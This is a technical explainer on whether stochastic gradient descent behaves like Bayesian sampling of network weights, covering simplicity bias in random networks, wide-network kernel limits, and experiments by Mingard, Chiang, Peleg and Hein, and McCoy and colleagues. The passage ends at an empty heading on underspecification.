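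No program can compute K(f) in general, so researchers substitute the compressed size of the function's output list and fit two constants. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for their seven-input network. In a sample of 100 million random weight settings, every high-probability function had a small compressed size. They extrapolated from the frequencies in a larger sample to estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, had little effect on the overall spread of probabilities.

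The bound is informative only if the system itself has a short description. Dingle and his co-authors illustrated this with a map defined by a random 32 × 32 matrix. A few outputs had most of the probability, but they weren't especially simple, because the matrix could favour arbitrary outputs. Standard network architectures meet the condition, since a few lines of code describe them.

### What the bound leaves open

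The bound implies that a function occupying a large share of parameter space must be simple, but it leaves open whether every simple function occupies a large share. Levin's theorem proves both directions for random programs run on a universal computer. The shortest program for an output is itself one of the possible draws, so every simple output has at least a certain probability. In a network, however, a function with a short program may correspond to hardly any settings of the weights.

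The bound can hold even when there is no bias. Mingard and colleagues note that it still holds as P(f) approaches a uniform distribution, though it is then loose for simple functions. It would also hold for an architecture that could only compute constant functions. The strong bias in Valle Pérez and colleagues' network is therefore an empirical finding that the bound helps to describe.

Copying a string of bits is a simple function with a tiny share of parameter space. A program for it takes one line, however long the string. But a plain fully connected network has separate weights for each output bit, and in a very wide random network the output bits are independent of one another. Copying a particular bit is as probable as inverting it, so each has probability at most 1/2. Copying 100 bits then has probability at most 2^−100, or about 10^−30. Trained networks have the same difficulty.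 If the training data contain only odd numbers written in binary, the last bit is always 1, and networks trained on them don't reliably copy even numbers.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives a smaller example for a perceptron with seven inputs. One function outputs 1 only on 1000000 and 0100000, and another only on 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity, but the second is much less probable. The input 0111111 shares many 1s with other inputs, so a perceptron with random weights tends to give it the same output as most of them.

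They also proved that such functions are rarely drawn, even taken together. Up to a constant factor, all the functions whose probability is at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−Δ), which is about 0.2% for Δ = 10. A random draw therefore usually gives a function whose probability is near the ceiling, even if most functions are far below it. If the function the designers want is far below the ceiling, a random draw is unlikely to produce it.

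Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, also has a very short program. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that parities are hard to learn for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof's guarantees of failure strengthen exponentially with the number of inputs that count towards the parity.

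The network prior is often compared with Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours short programs of every kind. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that treating the network prior as a proxy for the universal one "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". The comparison needs a lower bound that nobody has proved, and copying is a counterexample for plain networks, so "simple" has to mean simple for the architecture in question.

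### Very wide random networks

Theorists get actual probabilities instead of upper limits by letting the layers become infinitely wide. Each neuron adds up contributions from all the neurons in the layer below. With random weights and enough neurons, that sum is Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the sums for several inputs are jointly Gaussian. The network is then a Gaussian process, a random function whose values on any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. With a mean of zero, the distribution depends only on the kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs on inputs x and x′.

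Neal studied the case of one hidden layer in 1996. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended the argument to deep networks by making one layer after another infinitely wide, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) let all the layers grow together. One can compute the kernel layer by layer without drawing any weights. Let the weights into each layer have variance σ_w² divided by the number of incoming connections, let the biases (constants added to each neuron) have variance σ_b², and let φ be the activation function that each neuron applies to its sum. For inputs with d components,

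K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · (x·x′)/d

K_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[φ(z)φ(z′)],

where z and z′ are Gaussian with the variances and covariance given by K_l.

For ReLU neurons the expectation has a closed form. Without biases, and with σ_w² = 2 so that the size of the signal stays constant, each layer turns a correlation c between two inputs into

C(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

In a random ReLU network, two inputs that start with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. The probability that the network gives them outputs of the same sign rises from 50% to 84% over those ten layers. A deep random ReLU network therefore tends to give the same answer to almost all inputs, which makes it close to a constant function, the simplest kind of function.

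The kernel also yields an estimate of P(S), the prior probability of fitting the training set S. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it in a PAC-Bayes theorem, a type of result that bounds errors on new data by comparing a learner with a prior. For yes/no labels and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, a draw from the Bayesian posterior has an expected error rate ε on new examples that satisfies

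−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the expected error is at most 7% if random weights fit the training labels with probability 2^−1000. If every labelling is equally probable, P(S) is 2^−10,000 and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee when the prior assigns the training labels a relatively high probability, but only if the trained network is a draw from the posterior and the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. It does not cover a goal that depends on unfamiliar situations.

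### When random networks behave like random functions

The ReLU network's bias towards constants depends on a detail of the activation function. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, determined when a wide random network behaves like a random function instead. They scale the inputs to the same length, set the biases to zero and choose the weight variance so that the signal keeps its size from layer to layer. Take any fixed set of inputs in which none is a multiple of another. The correlation between the network's outputs on two such inputs then falls to zero exponentially with depth if and only if φ is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard Gaussian:

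E[φ(z)] = 0, with z drawn from N(0, 1).

The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, because its positive and negative halves cancel. ReLU doesn't, since its outputs are never negative and average about 0.40. Subtracting that average from every ReLU's output satisfies the condition.

The proof follows the correlation c between two inputs through the layers. Dunbar and Aaronson write φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are independent building blocks under a Gaussian, and find that each layer replaces c with

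C(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + …,

where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The constant term p₀ is the squared mean of φ divided by its mean square. If p₀ is positive, even uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer, and the correlation never returns to zero. If p₀ is zero and φ is nonlinear, some of the weight falls on c² and higher powers, which are smaller than c for correlations between 0 and 1, so repeated layers shrink the correlation towards zero.

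Each layer multiplies a small correlation by p₁, which is about 0.93 for tanh and 0.73 for the shifted ReLU. Ten layers of tanh therefore roughly halve a small correlation, while ten layers of shifted ReLU reduce it to about 4% of its original value.

In the limit, every labelling of the chosen inputs is about equally probable. This is the uniform distribution of the three-bit example, in which a perfect proxy score gave no information about the goal. The compression bound still applies to such a network, because its description is short, but the bound is uninformative here. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises related work on less extreme cases, in which moving random networks towards a "chaotic" regime weakened their bias towards simple functions and worsened their accuracy on new data.

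The theorem is limited to untrained networks. It also relies on an approximation that ignores the smallest effects of finite width, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson proposed untrained networks as a test case for a conjecture about interpretability. The conjecture is roughly that when a random network has an extremely rare property, a short explanation of that property should exist.

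### Training in the tangent kernel limit

Training a very wide network requires only a slight change to each weight. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* informally explains the consequences. Over such small changes, the output is nearly a linear function of the weights, with slopes set by the random initial weights. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step that changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x. It is the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. In the limit of infinite width, Θ does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

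Let X be the training inputs, y their target values and f₀ the random function at the start. Under squared error and very small steps, the remaining error on the training set after time t is

f_t(X) − y = e^(−Θ(X,X)·t) · (f₀(X) − y).

It shrinks to zero, and the output on any other input x ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + A · (y − f₀(X)), where A = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Training thus keeps the initial random function and adds a correction that cancels its errors on the training set and spreads to other inputs according to Θ. Since f₀ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel K, networks trained to convergence from random starts also follow a Gaussian process, and a little algebra gives its mean and covariance. The Bayesian posterior, which here keeps only random networks whose outputs on X equal y exactly, uses B = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ in place of A:

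| Distribution | Mean at x | Covariance between x and x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | B y | K(x, x′) − B K(X, X) B′ᵀ |
| trained from random starts | A y | K(x, x′) − B K(X, X) B′ᵀ + (A − B) K(X, X) (A′ − B′)ᵀ |

(A′ and B′ are the same quantities for x′.) The two distributions are equal if A = B. This happens when only the last layer trains, because Θ is then proportional to K. When all layers train, the earlier layers add terms to Θ, and the means generally differ. At any single input, the trained networks then vary at least as much as the posterior, because the extra term in their variance can't be negative.

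The difference between the posterior and the distribution of trained networks is easy to calculate for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Suppose the outputs are scaled to have prior variance 1, the only training example has target 1, and a second input has correlation 0.5 with the training input. On the second input, the posterior has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.79, while trained networks have mean 0.47 and standard deviation 0.81. If the goal is a positive output on that input, a posterior draw achieves it with probability 78% and a trained network with probability 72%.

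In this limit, the distribution is fixed once training converges, and further steps do not bring it closer to the posterior. Before convergence, the exponential in the error formula separates the error into patterns, the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X), and the network learns each one at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn, so early stopping leaves part of the random initial function in place.

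The eigenvectors define exactly which functions a network learns easily. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* found that most of them were waves for a small network with inputs spread along an interval. It also notes that it is hard to translate a question such as whether a network is deceptive into a statement about waves.

### Noise and very long runs

Gradient descent with the right kind of noise does sample the posterior. In Langevin dynamics, the weights ω move down the gradient of a cost C while Gaussian noise pushes them equally strongly in every direction. Let C be the error summed over all training examples, plus a penalty on large weights. As Smith and Le (2017) describe in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the distribution of the weights then approaches one proportional to e^(−C(ω)/T) as the running time goes to infinity, where T is the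 temperature of the noise. At T = 1, this is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior on the weights. It makes badly fitting networks less probable, whereas P_B discards every network with an error.

The chance of ending in a particular valley of the cost surface then depends on both its depth and its breadth. If two valleys are equally deep, the broader one is more probable, which is the volume hypothesis in its purest form. The difference can be very large in high dimensions. For example, halving a valley's curvature in each of 1,000 directions, with its depth unchanged, makes it about 2^500 times as probable.

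The difficulty is the infinite running time. By a standard estimate, the time needed to leave a valley grows as e^(ΔC/T), where ΔC is the height of the lowest pass. Because C is a sum over examples, passes get higher as the data set grows. With 10,000 examples, a pass that raises the error by only 0.01 per example has a height of 100, and at T = 1 the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. This may be less of a problem for real networks, since Valle Pérez and colleagues cite evidence that the region of zero error is mostly flat and connected.

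Even where the loss is flat, the noise still has to move the weights away from their starting values. For a learning rate ε and N examples, each step adds noise with variance 2ε/N to every weight. With a trillion examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights with variance 1/1000, the noise needs about five billion steps to spread the weights as widely as the initial distribution did. By comparison, van der Wal and colleagues trained their language models for 143,000 steps.

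SGD's noise comes from the random choice of batches and depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ at the current weights. Smith and Le calculate its overall scale as roughly εN/B, where ε is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. If the noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points, SGD would be a form of Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to that scale. In the two-weight perceptron, however, SGD never changes w2, while Langevin noise would eventually erase its starting value. Under squared error, SGD's noise also disappears wherever the network fits every example exactly, so SGD stays at such a point once it arrives, while Langevin dynamics would keep moving through the region of good fits.

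Smith and Le found indirect evidence that SGD's noise still favours broad valleys. They trained a network with 800 hidden neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the batch size. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate size, and the best size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if there were a best noise scale. But many distributions over functions could produce the same peak in accuracy.

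The predicted effect of more training steps depends on the theory. Under Langevin dynamics, more steps bring the distribution closer to the posterior, while in the tangent kernel limit the distribution converges to something other than the posterior. With cross-entropy loss, training may have no stopping point, and longer training can overshoot the posterior, as it did in the perceptron. Whether SGD approximates the posterior therefore depends on the training setup and the length of the run, and none of these limits implies the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks.

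### Which assumptions fail for large models

The compression bound also holds for large models, because even their architectures have short descriptions. But it only concerns random weights, and it is unclear how much of the prior's bias survives training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines experimentally whether a bias towards simplicity at initialization is still visible after training.

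A more basic problem with the wide-network limits is that they take the width to infinity while the number of data points stays finite, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) spells out for the Gaussian process. Large language models have layers thousands of neurons wide but train on trillions of tokens. They also don't predict every training token correctly, so no network would pass the filter that defines P_B, and a softer posterior like Smith and Le's has to replace it. When developers later fine-tune such a model or train it on rewards, they start from the pretrained weights, so the relevant starting distribution is whatever pretraining produced, and there is no formula for it.

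The tangent kernel is also fixed only in a particular infinite-width limit. As the width n grows towards this limit, training changes each hidden neuron's response by an amount proportional to 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons per layer, this is about 1% of the change in the output. In the limit, the network fits its data by recombining features (the patterns its hidden neurons respond to) that were present at random initialisation. In practice hidden neurons learn new features, although researchers dispute how much of a network's performance depends on this. Theorists can scale the weights and learning rates differently so that features keep changing at infinite width. The kernel then depends on the data and changes during training, and the simple formulas for the mean and covariance no longer apply.

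Much of the recent theory that lets features change studies narrower problems, often parity, where the network has to discover which k of its many inputs matter. *Sometimes less is more* describes several results. In 2024, researchers showed that a two-layer network can learn such parities with a variant of SGD that uses only the signs of the gradients. The number of examples it needs matches a known lower limit for a broad class of learning algorithms. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved in 2025 that a single attention head, the component a transformer uses to select relevant parts of its input, can efficiently find the k inputs, but a plain network with equivalent parameters cannot. Work from 2026 found that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn the correct function from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

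## Experiments comparing SGD with random sampling of weights

Theory doesn't settle how far P_SGD is from the posterior P_B, so researchers have tried to measure the gap. The volume hypothesis predicts that the gap is small for each function. People also use the name for a weaker claim, that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data do about as well on new data as trained ones. The weaker claim could hold even if training and random sampling favoured different functions with similar error rates. An argument about a goal usually needs the stronger claim, because two functions with the same error rate can differ on the inputs that matter.

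### What untrained networks compute

Both claims require a prior P(f) that favours functions which do well on new data. The seven-input network described earlier had a strong bias towards simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues also studied a larger network on a sample of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For this network, they measured a function's complexity by its critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different output. Functions with a low ratio had much higher prior probability.

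A perceptron with a bias term shows the same tendency. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online explanation of this research, calculated some of the probabilities for a perceptron with two yes/no inputs. Both weights and the bias were drawn uniformly from the same interval around zero. The constant function 1 has probability 13/48, OR has 2/48 and AND has 1/48. By symmetry the constant 0 also has 13/48, so more than half of all draws produce a constant function.

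"Simple" here means simple by some practical measure. Another commenter objected that these measures detect only certain kinds of regularity, and that it is therefore misleading to say that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity fill parameter space. Chris Mingard, the lead researcher on several of these papers, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here, and added that the compression bound fits the data well with several measures.

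The bias also depends on the activation function and the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the output without changing any yes/no answer, so scale has no effect on P(f). Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so scale matters in tanh networks. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Yang and Salman that deep tanh networks lose their simplicity bias once the weight variance passes a threshold. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues more generally that a bias toward simple functions comes from particular components, such as ReLU, and that other choices bias random networks toward more complex functions.

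A simplicity bias helps only if the task is simple too, as MNIST appears to be. Its images have 784 pixels, but their effective dimension is about 15, according to one estimate that Mingard and colleagues cite.

### A million trained networks

The most detailed test of the stronger claim is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD and P_B for individual functions. Their main experiment used MNIST with the digits relabelled as even or odd, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. It had four steps:

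1. Fix 10,000 training images and 100 test images. A function is a labelling of the test images by a network that gets every training image right, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.
2. Train the network from a fresh random start until it first gets through the training set with no errors, and record its 100 test labels.
3. Repeat this a million times. The share of runs that end in a given labelling is the estimate of P_SGD for that function.
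4. Estimate P_B for the same functions and compare.

Step 4 needed an approximation, because random weights would practically never fit 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with the Gaussian process that it approaches at infinite width. For squared-error loss, they treated the labels as targets of −1 and 1, drew a million sets of outputs from the Gaussian process posterior, and labeled each output by its sign. This differs slightly from P_B as defined earlier, which requires only the right labels, not outputs close to the targets. For cross-entropy loss, they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, and the match was somewhat looser.

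With squared error, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both distributions. Their probabilities under SGD and under the Gaussian process typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

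SGD and random sampling agreed this closely even though a huge number of functions were possible. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three or fewer errors, but both methods nearly always picked one of these. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the network's inductive bias is present before training.

But the number of matching functions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If SGD and the Gaussian process misclassify each image at similar rates, that alone is nearly enough to make them agree on hundreds of labellings. Counting probabilities within a factor of ten as a match is also loose for some purposes, since a function with probability 1% under the posterior could have probability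 0.1% or 10% under SGD.

The correlation held for other data and architectures:

- **Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST).** Mingard and colleagues tested fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.
- **Film reviews (IMDb).** An LSTM, which reads text in sequence, learned to tell positive from negative reviews. It had 45,000 training reviews and 50 test reviews, and the estimate of its distribution came from 10,000 runs.
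- **Ionosphere measurements.** A network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on just 301 examples. Here the trained networks had the lower average error, 4.59% against 5.41% for the Gaussian process.

On MNIST, SGD and random sampling agreed much more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Larger test sets are infeasible because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

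Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the tangent kernel limit, which matched SGD less well than the posterior did. About a third of the SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in ten million tangent kernel samples.

### Where training departs from the posterior

P_B doesn't depend on batch size or the choice of optimiser, so any effect of these settings is a departure from it. Mingard and colleagues call such effects "second order", which is accurate on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but the effects on error rates can be large. With Adam and cross-entropy loss on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the most probable functions nearly as probable as they were at batch size 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave lower error instead.

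The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Training for longer made little difference in this setting, and Adagrad's distribution still correlated closely with the posterior after it continued for 64 passes through the data without errors.

Architecture is different because it can change the posterior itself. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region of an image, lowered a convolutional network's error on clothing images from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate function the experimenters found became more probable under both Adam and the Gaussian process, so in this case the posterior correctly predicted the direction of the change.

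The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The average error was then 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Training still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, since functions found in both samples made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws. But those functions made up only 24.3% of the training runs, and the other runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process sample didn't contain.

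Their explanation is that SGD follows the posterior only where the posterior is very uneven. If one function occupies a region of parameter space a billion times larger than another's, its basin of attraction will probably be larger too, whatever the details of the training procedure. If the regions are closer in size, those details can decide the outcome. They compare this to RNA evolution, which tends to arrive first at the structures that many different gene sequences produce. Unlike Langevin dynamics, this mechanism doesn't need an enormously long run.

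If this explanation is right, the volume hypothesis should be least reliable when several functions have similar shares of the posterior. This could easily happen with a goal that concerns unfamiliar situations. The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images, and the networks classified nearly all of them correctly, so the experiments don't measure how well SGD and the posterior agree under other conditions.

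### Can a Gaussian process stand in for a trained network?

Critics of this work object to its use of the Gaussian process, which can only recombine random features, while trained networks can also learn new ones. For example, a network trained on photographs may form a neuron that responds to cars. A Gaussian process could match that neuron's output on the training images with a huge weighted sum of random features, but the sum might behave differently on other images. So even if Gaussian processes and trained networks agree on small tasks like MNIST, they may disagree on tasks where learned features matter.

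Mingard replies that he uses the Gaussian process to measure the volume of each function near the starting weights, not to model how the network works inside. He also argues that learning features doesn't affect inductive bias under random sampling. If we draw the early layers at random, freeze them, and sample only the last layer, discarding every network that doesn't fit the training data, we get the same distribution over functions as when we sample all the layers together. He thinks networks learn features because they are too narrow to do without them. An image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, consists of about 200,000 numbers, and the layers of a typical image network are at least a hundred times narrower. Random early layers of that width would lose too much information, so training has to adjust them.

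The argument about freezing layers is correct for random sampling, but the critics' point was about SGD. There are at least three ways to fit a function that a narrow network with random early layers can't express: widening the network and training only its last layer, redrawing all the weights until they fit, or training all the layers with SGD. Mingard's argument doesn't show that SGD has the same inductive bias as the other two. The mathematics of very wide networks also gives the critics some support. In the infinite-width limit, requiring random weights to fit the data changes only the last layer's distribution, whereas SGD can still learn features under the alternative scaling described earlier.

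Mingard called his position a conjecture and said he would accept it only once someone found a rigorous way to compare randomly sampled networks of finite width with the same networks trained by SGD. His own paper cites some evidence against it, from 2020 work that sampled finite-width networks approximately, without a Gaussian process, and found larger differences from SGD.

### Drawing weights until they fit

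The most direct comparison samples the posterior of a finite network by brute force. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, did this with a procedure they call "guess and check". They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tested the network on the training set, and started again if it made any mistake. This procedure is equally likely to return any set of weights that fits the training data, so any bias towards particular functions must come from the volume of weight space they occupy.

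Random sampling is practical only for tiny training sets, because a random guesser gets n yes/no labels right with probability 2^−n, which is about one in four billion for 32 labels. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their network was LeNet, an early convolutional design, with a little over 10,000 weights. Even this network is large for so little data, and they showed that it could fit the training set perfectly and still get 10,000 test images wrong.

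Networks found by guess and check did much better than that. Chiang and colleagues report test accuracy comparable to SGD's when they compared the two methods within bins of similar training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. Without the bins, they acknowledge, SGD would do "much much better", because most guessed networks have a high loss even when they classify every training example correctly. But the volume hypothesis is about what random sampling usually finds, and comparing only networks with similar loss removes part of the difference between the methods. They also tried larger training sets, using optimisers that search locally without gradients, and again found similar accuracy, but they note that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

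*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of the apparent agreement to the starting weights. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network doesn't change its answers, so guess and check works equally well whatever range the weights are drawn from, but SGD is sensitive to that range. If the starting weights are as large as in Chiang and colleagues' setup, the outputs are also large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as every label is right. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD effectively stops at a network that only just fits.

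To test this, Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights drawn from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

SGD and random sampling performed nearly equally only when SGD's starting weights put it at a disadvantage. With standard starting weights, SGD made fewer than a quarter as many errors. Peleg and Hein then ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found and that already fit all 16 images. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the results looked just like those from ordinary starting weights. Functions as good as the ones SGD finds must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data.

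The perceptron example showed a similar difference between stopping at the first fit and continuing to train. But extra training can't fully explain the difference between SGD and guess and check. After a single pass through the data, properly initialised SGD reached losses similar to those of guess and check, and it was more accurate at the same loss.

If we treat training accuracy as the proxy and test accuracy as the goal, both methods produced networks with a perfect proxy score, but their average goal scores differed by more than 13 percentage points. Garrabrant worried that local search would do worse on the goal than sampling at the same proxy score, but here it did better. However, the goal here is accuracy on more images of the same two digits, which is very different from the kind of goal he had in mind.

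These results don't refute Mingard and colleagues' finding, because the experimental conditions were very different. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images and a Gaussian process in place of random sampling, while the guess and check experiment used real random sampling but only 16 images. The agreement Mingard and colleagues measured became closer with more data, so it may be poor at 16 images, but nobody can run guess and check on 10,000 images to find out.

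### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of their networks, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers). They used at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10.

| Change | Guess and check accuracy | SGD accuracy | Chance that random weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| wider layers | about the same | improves | about the same |
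| more layers | falls | falls or stays level | falls |

Wider networks therefore do better because of SGD, while the harm from depth comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein found that in wider networks SGD moves the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, further from the data, while random sampling hardly moves it.

Chiang and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that widening a network increases the volume of good solutions. The results differ because the two papers adjust the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues divide a network's output by the product of its layers' overall weight sizes, which isn't comparable between narrow and wide networks. Peleg and Hein divide by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input. Among randomly sampled networks in the same bin of adjusted loss, wider ones do better under the first adjustment and worse under the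 second. Plain test accuracy, which needs no adjustment, stays about the same as width increases.

The result on depth may be specific to small training sets. Peleg and Hein note that deeper networks do well in practice when there is enough data. They suspect that deeper networks found by guess and check would too, but sampling takes too much compute to test this. If the result on width carries over to larger training sets, the gap between SGD and random sampling should be bigger in the networks used in practice, which are far wider than the ones tested.

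### Proofs that random fitting networks generalise

At least half of the weaker claim has mathematical support. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that guess and check usually finds a network with low error if a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels.

The proof counts the ways in which a wide network can imitate a narrow one. Take a network with one hidden layer, and let each weight have Q possible values, including zero. The wide network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and all its other neurons have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then be anything at all, so a great many settings compute the teacher's function. If p is the probability that random weights do so, guess and check should need about 1/p attempts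 or fewer to find a fit. In effect it picks from a list of about 1/p candidates, and a learner with a short list needs few examples to rule out the bad ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

For example, suppose there are 10 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the wide network has 1,000, and each weight has 16 possible values. The wide network can imitate the teacher with only 1,050 of its 11,000 weights fixed. About 59,000 examples are then enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. A standard bound that counts every setting of the wide network's weights would require about 610,000.

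Buzaglo and colleagues mostly assume that weights take finitely many values and that labels contain no mistakes. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to deep networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of the teacher then have zero volume, so the proof must use a region around each copy where the weights give almost the same function. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

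These theorems show that SGD isn't needed for good accuracy on new data from the same source, provided that a small network can reproduce the labels. They don't show that SGD is equivalent to randomly sampling networks that fit the training data. A network sampled this way can have a low error while SGD finds one with a much lower error, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the training labels, which the random network must still fit. If the adversary corrupts a fraction c of the labels, the bound on the error is roughly W·c, so for a network 1,000 neurons wide it is informative only when well under one label in a thousand is wrong. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels, about one in ten was wrong, since half of the random labels would be right by chance. The bound is uninformative at that noise level, but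 the Gaussian process still got about 94% of the test images right, and the networks trained by gradient descent got about 87% right.

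## Training the same network many times, and comparing many published models

Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets, but every finished training run is a draw from P_SGD. Researchers repeat the training, changing only the seed, and compare the finished models. The most informative inputs are those for which the training data don't determine the right answer, since the runs usually agree on the rest. A hundred runs give a fair estimate of how often a common behaviour occurs, but would probably miss one that occurs in one run in a thousand.

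### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers adapted it to new tasks by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

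The 100 models behaved similarly on new MNLI sentence pairs. On average, two models gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs. For 72% of them, either all 100 models were right or all 100 were wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made up of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. HANS has only two labels, for whether or not the first sentence implies the second, so guessing would score 50%.

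| Sentence pairs | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, misleading passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The shortcut gives the wrong answer in the last three rows. The 100 models differed sharply on swapped subjects, but all of them failed on passives. So nearly all of P_SGD's probability can lie on functions that make the same mistake on one kind of unfamiliar input, even though those functions behave very differently on another kind.

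McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, which makes the choice between them nearly arbitrary. Later work on the same 100 models supports part of this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by basin, where two models share a basin if a path of low loss connects their weights. This grouping almost exactly matched a grouping by performance on the word-overlap pairs. The models that used syntax were in a different region of parameter space from those that used the shortcut, even though every run had started from the same pretrained weights.

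### Underspecification

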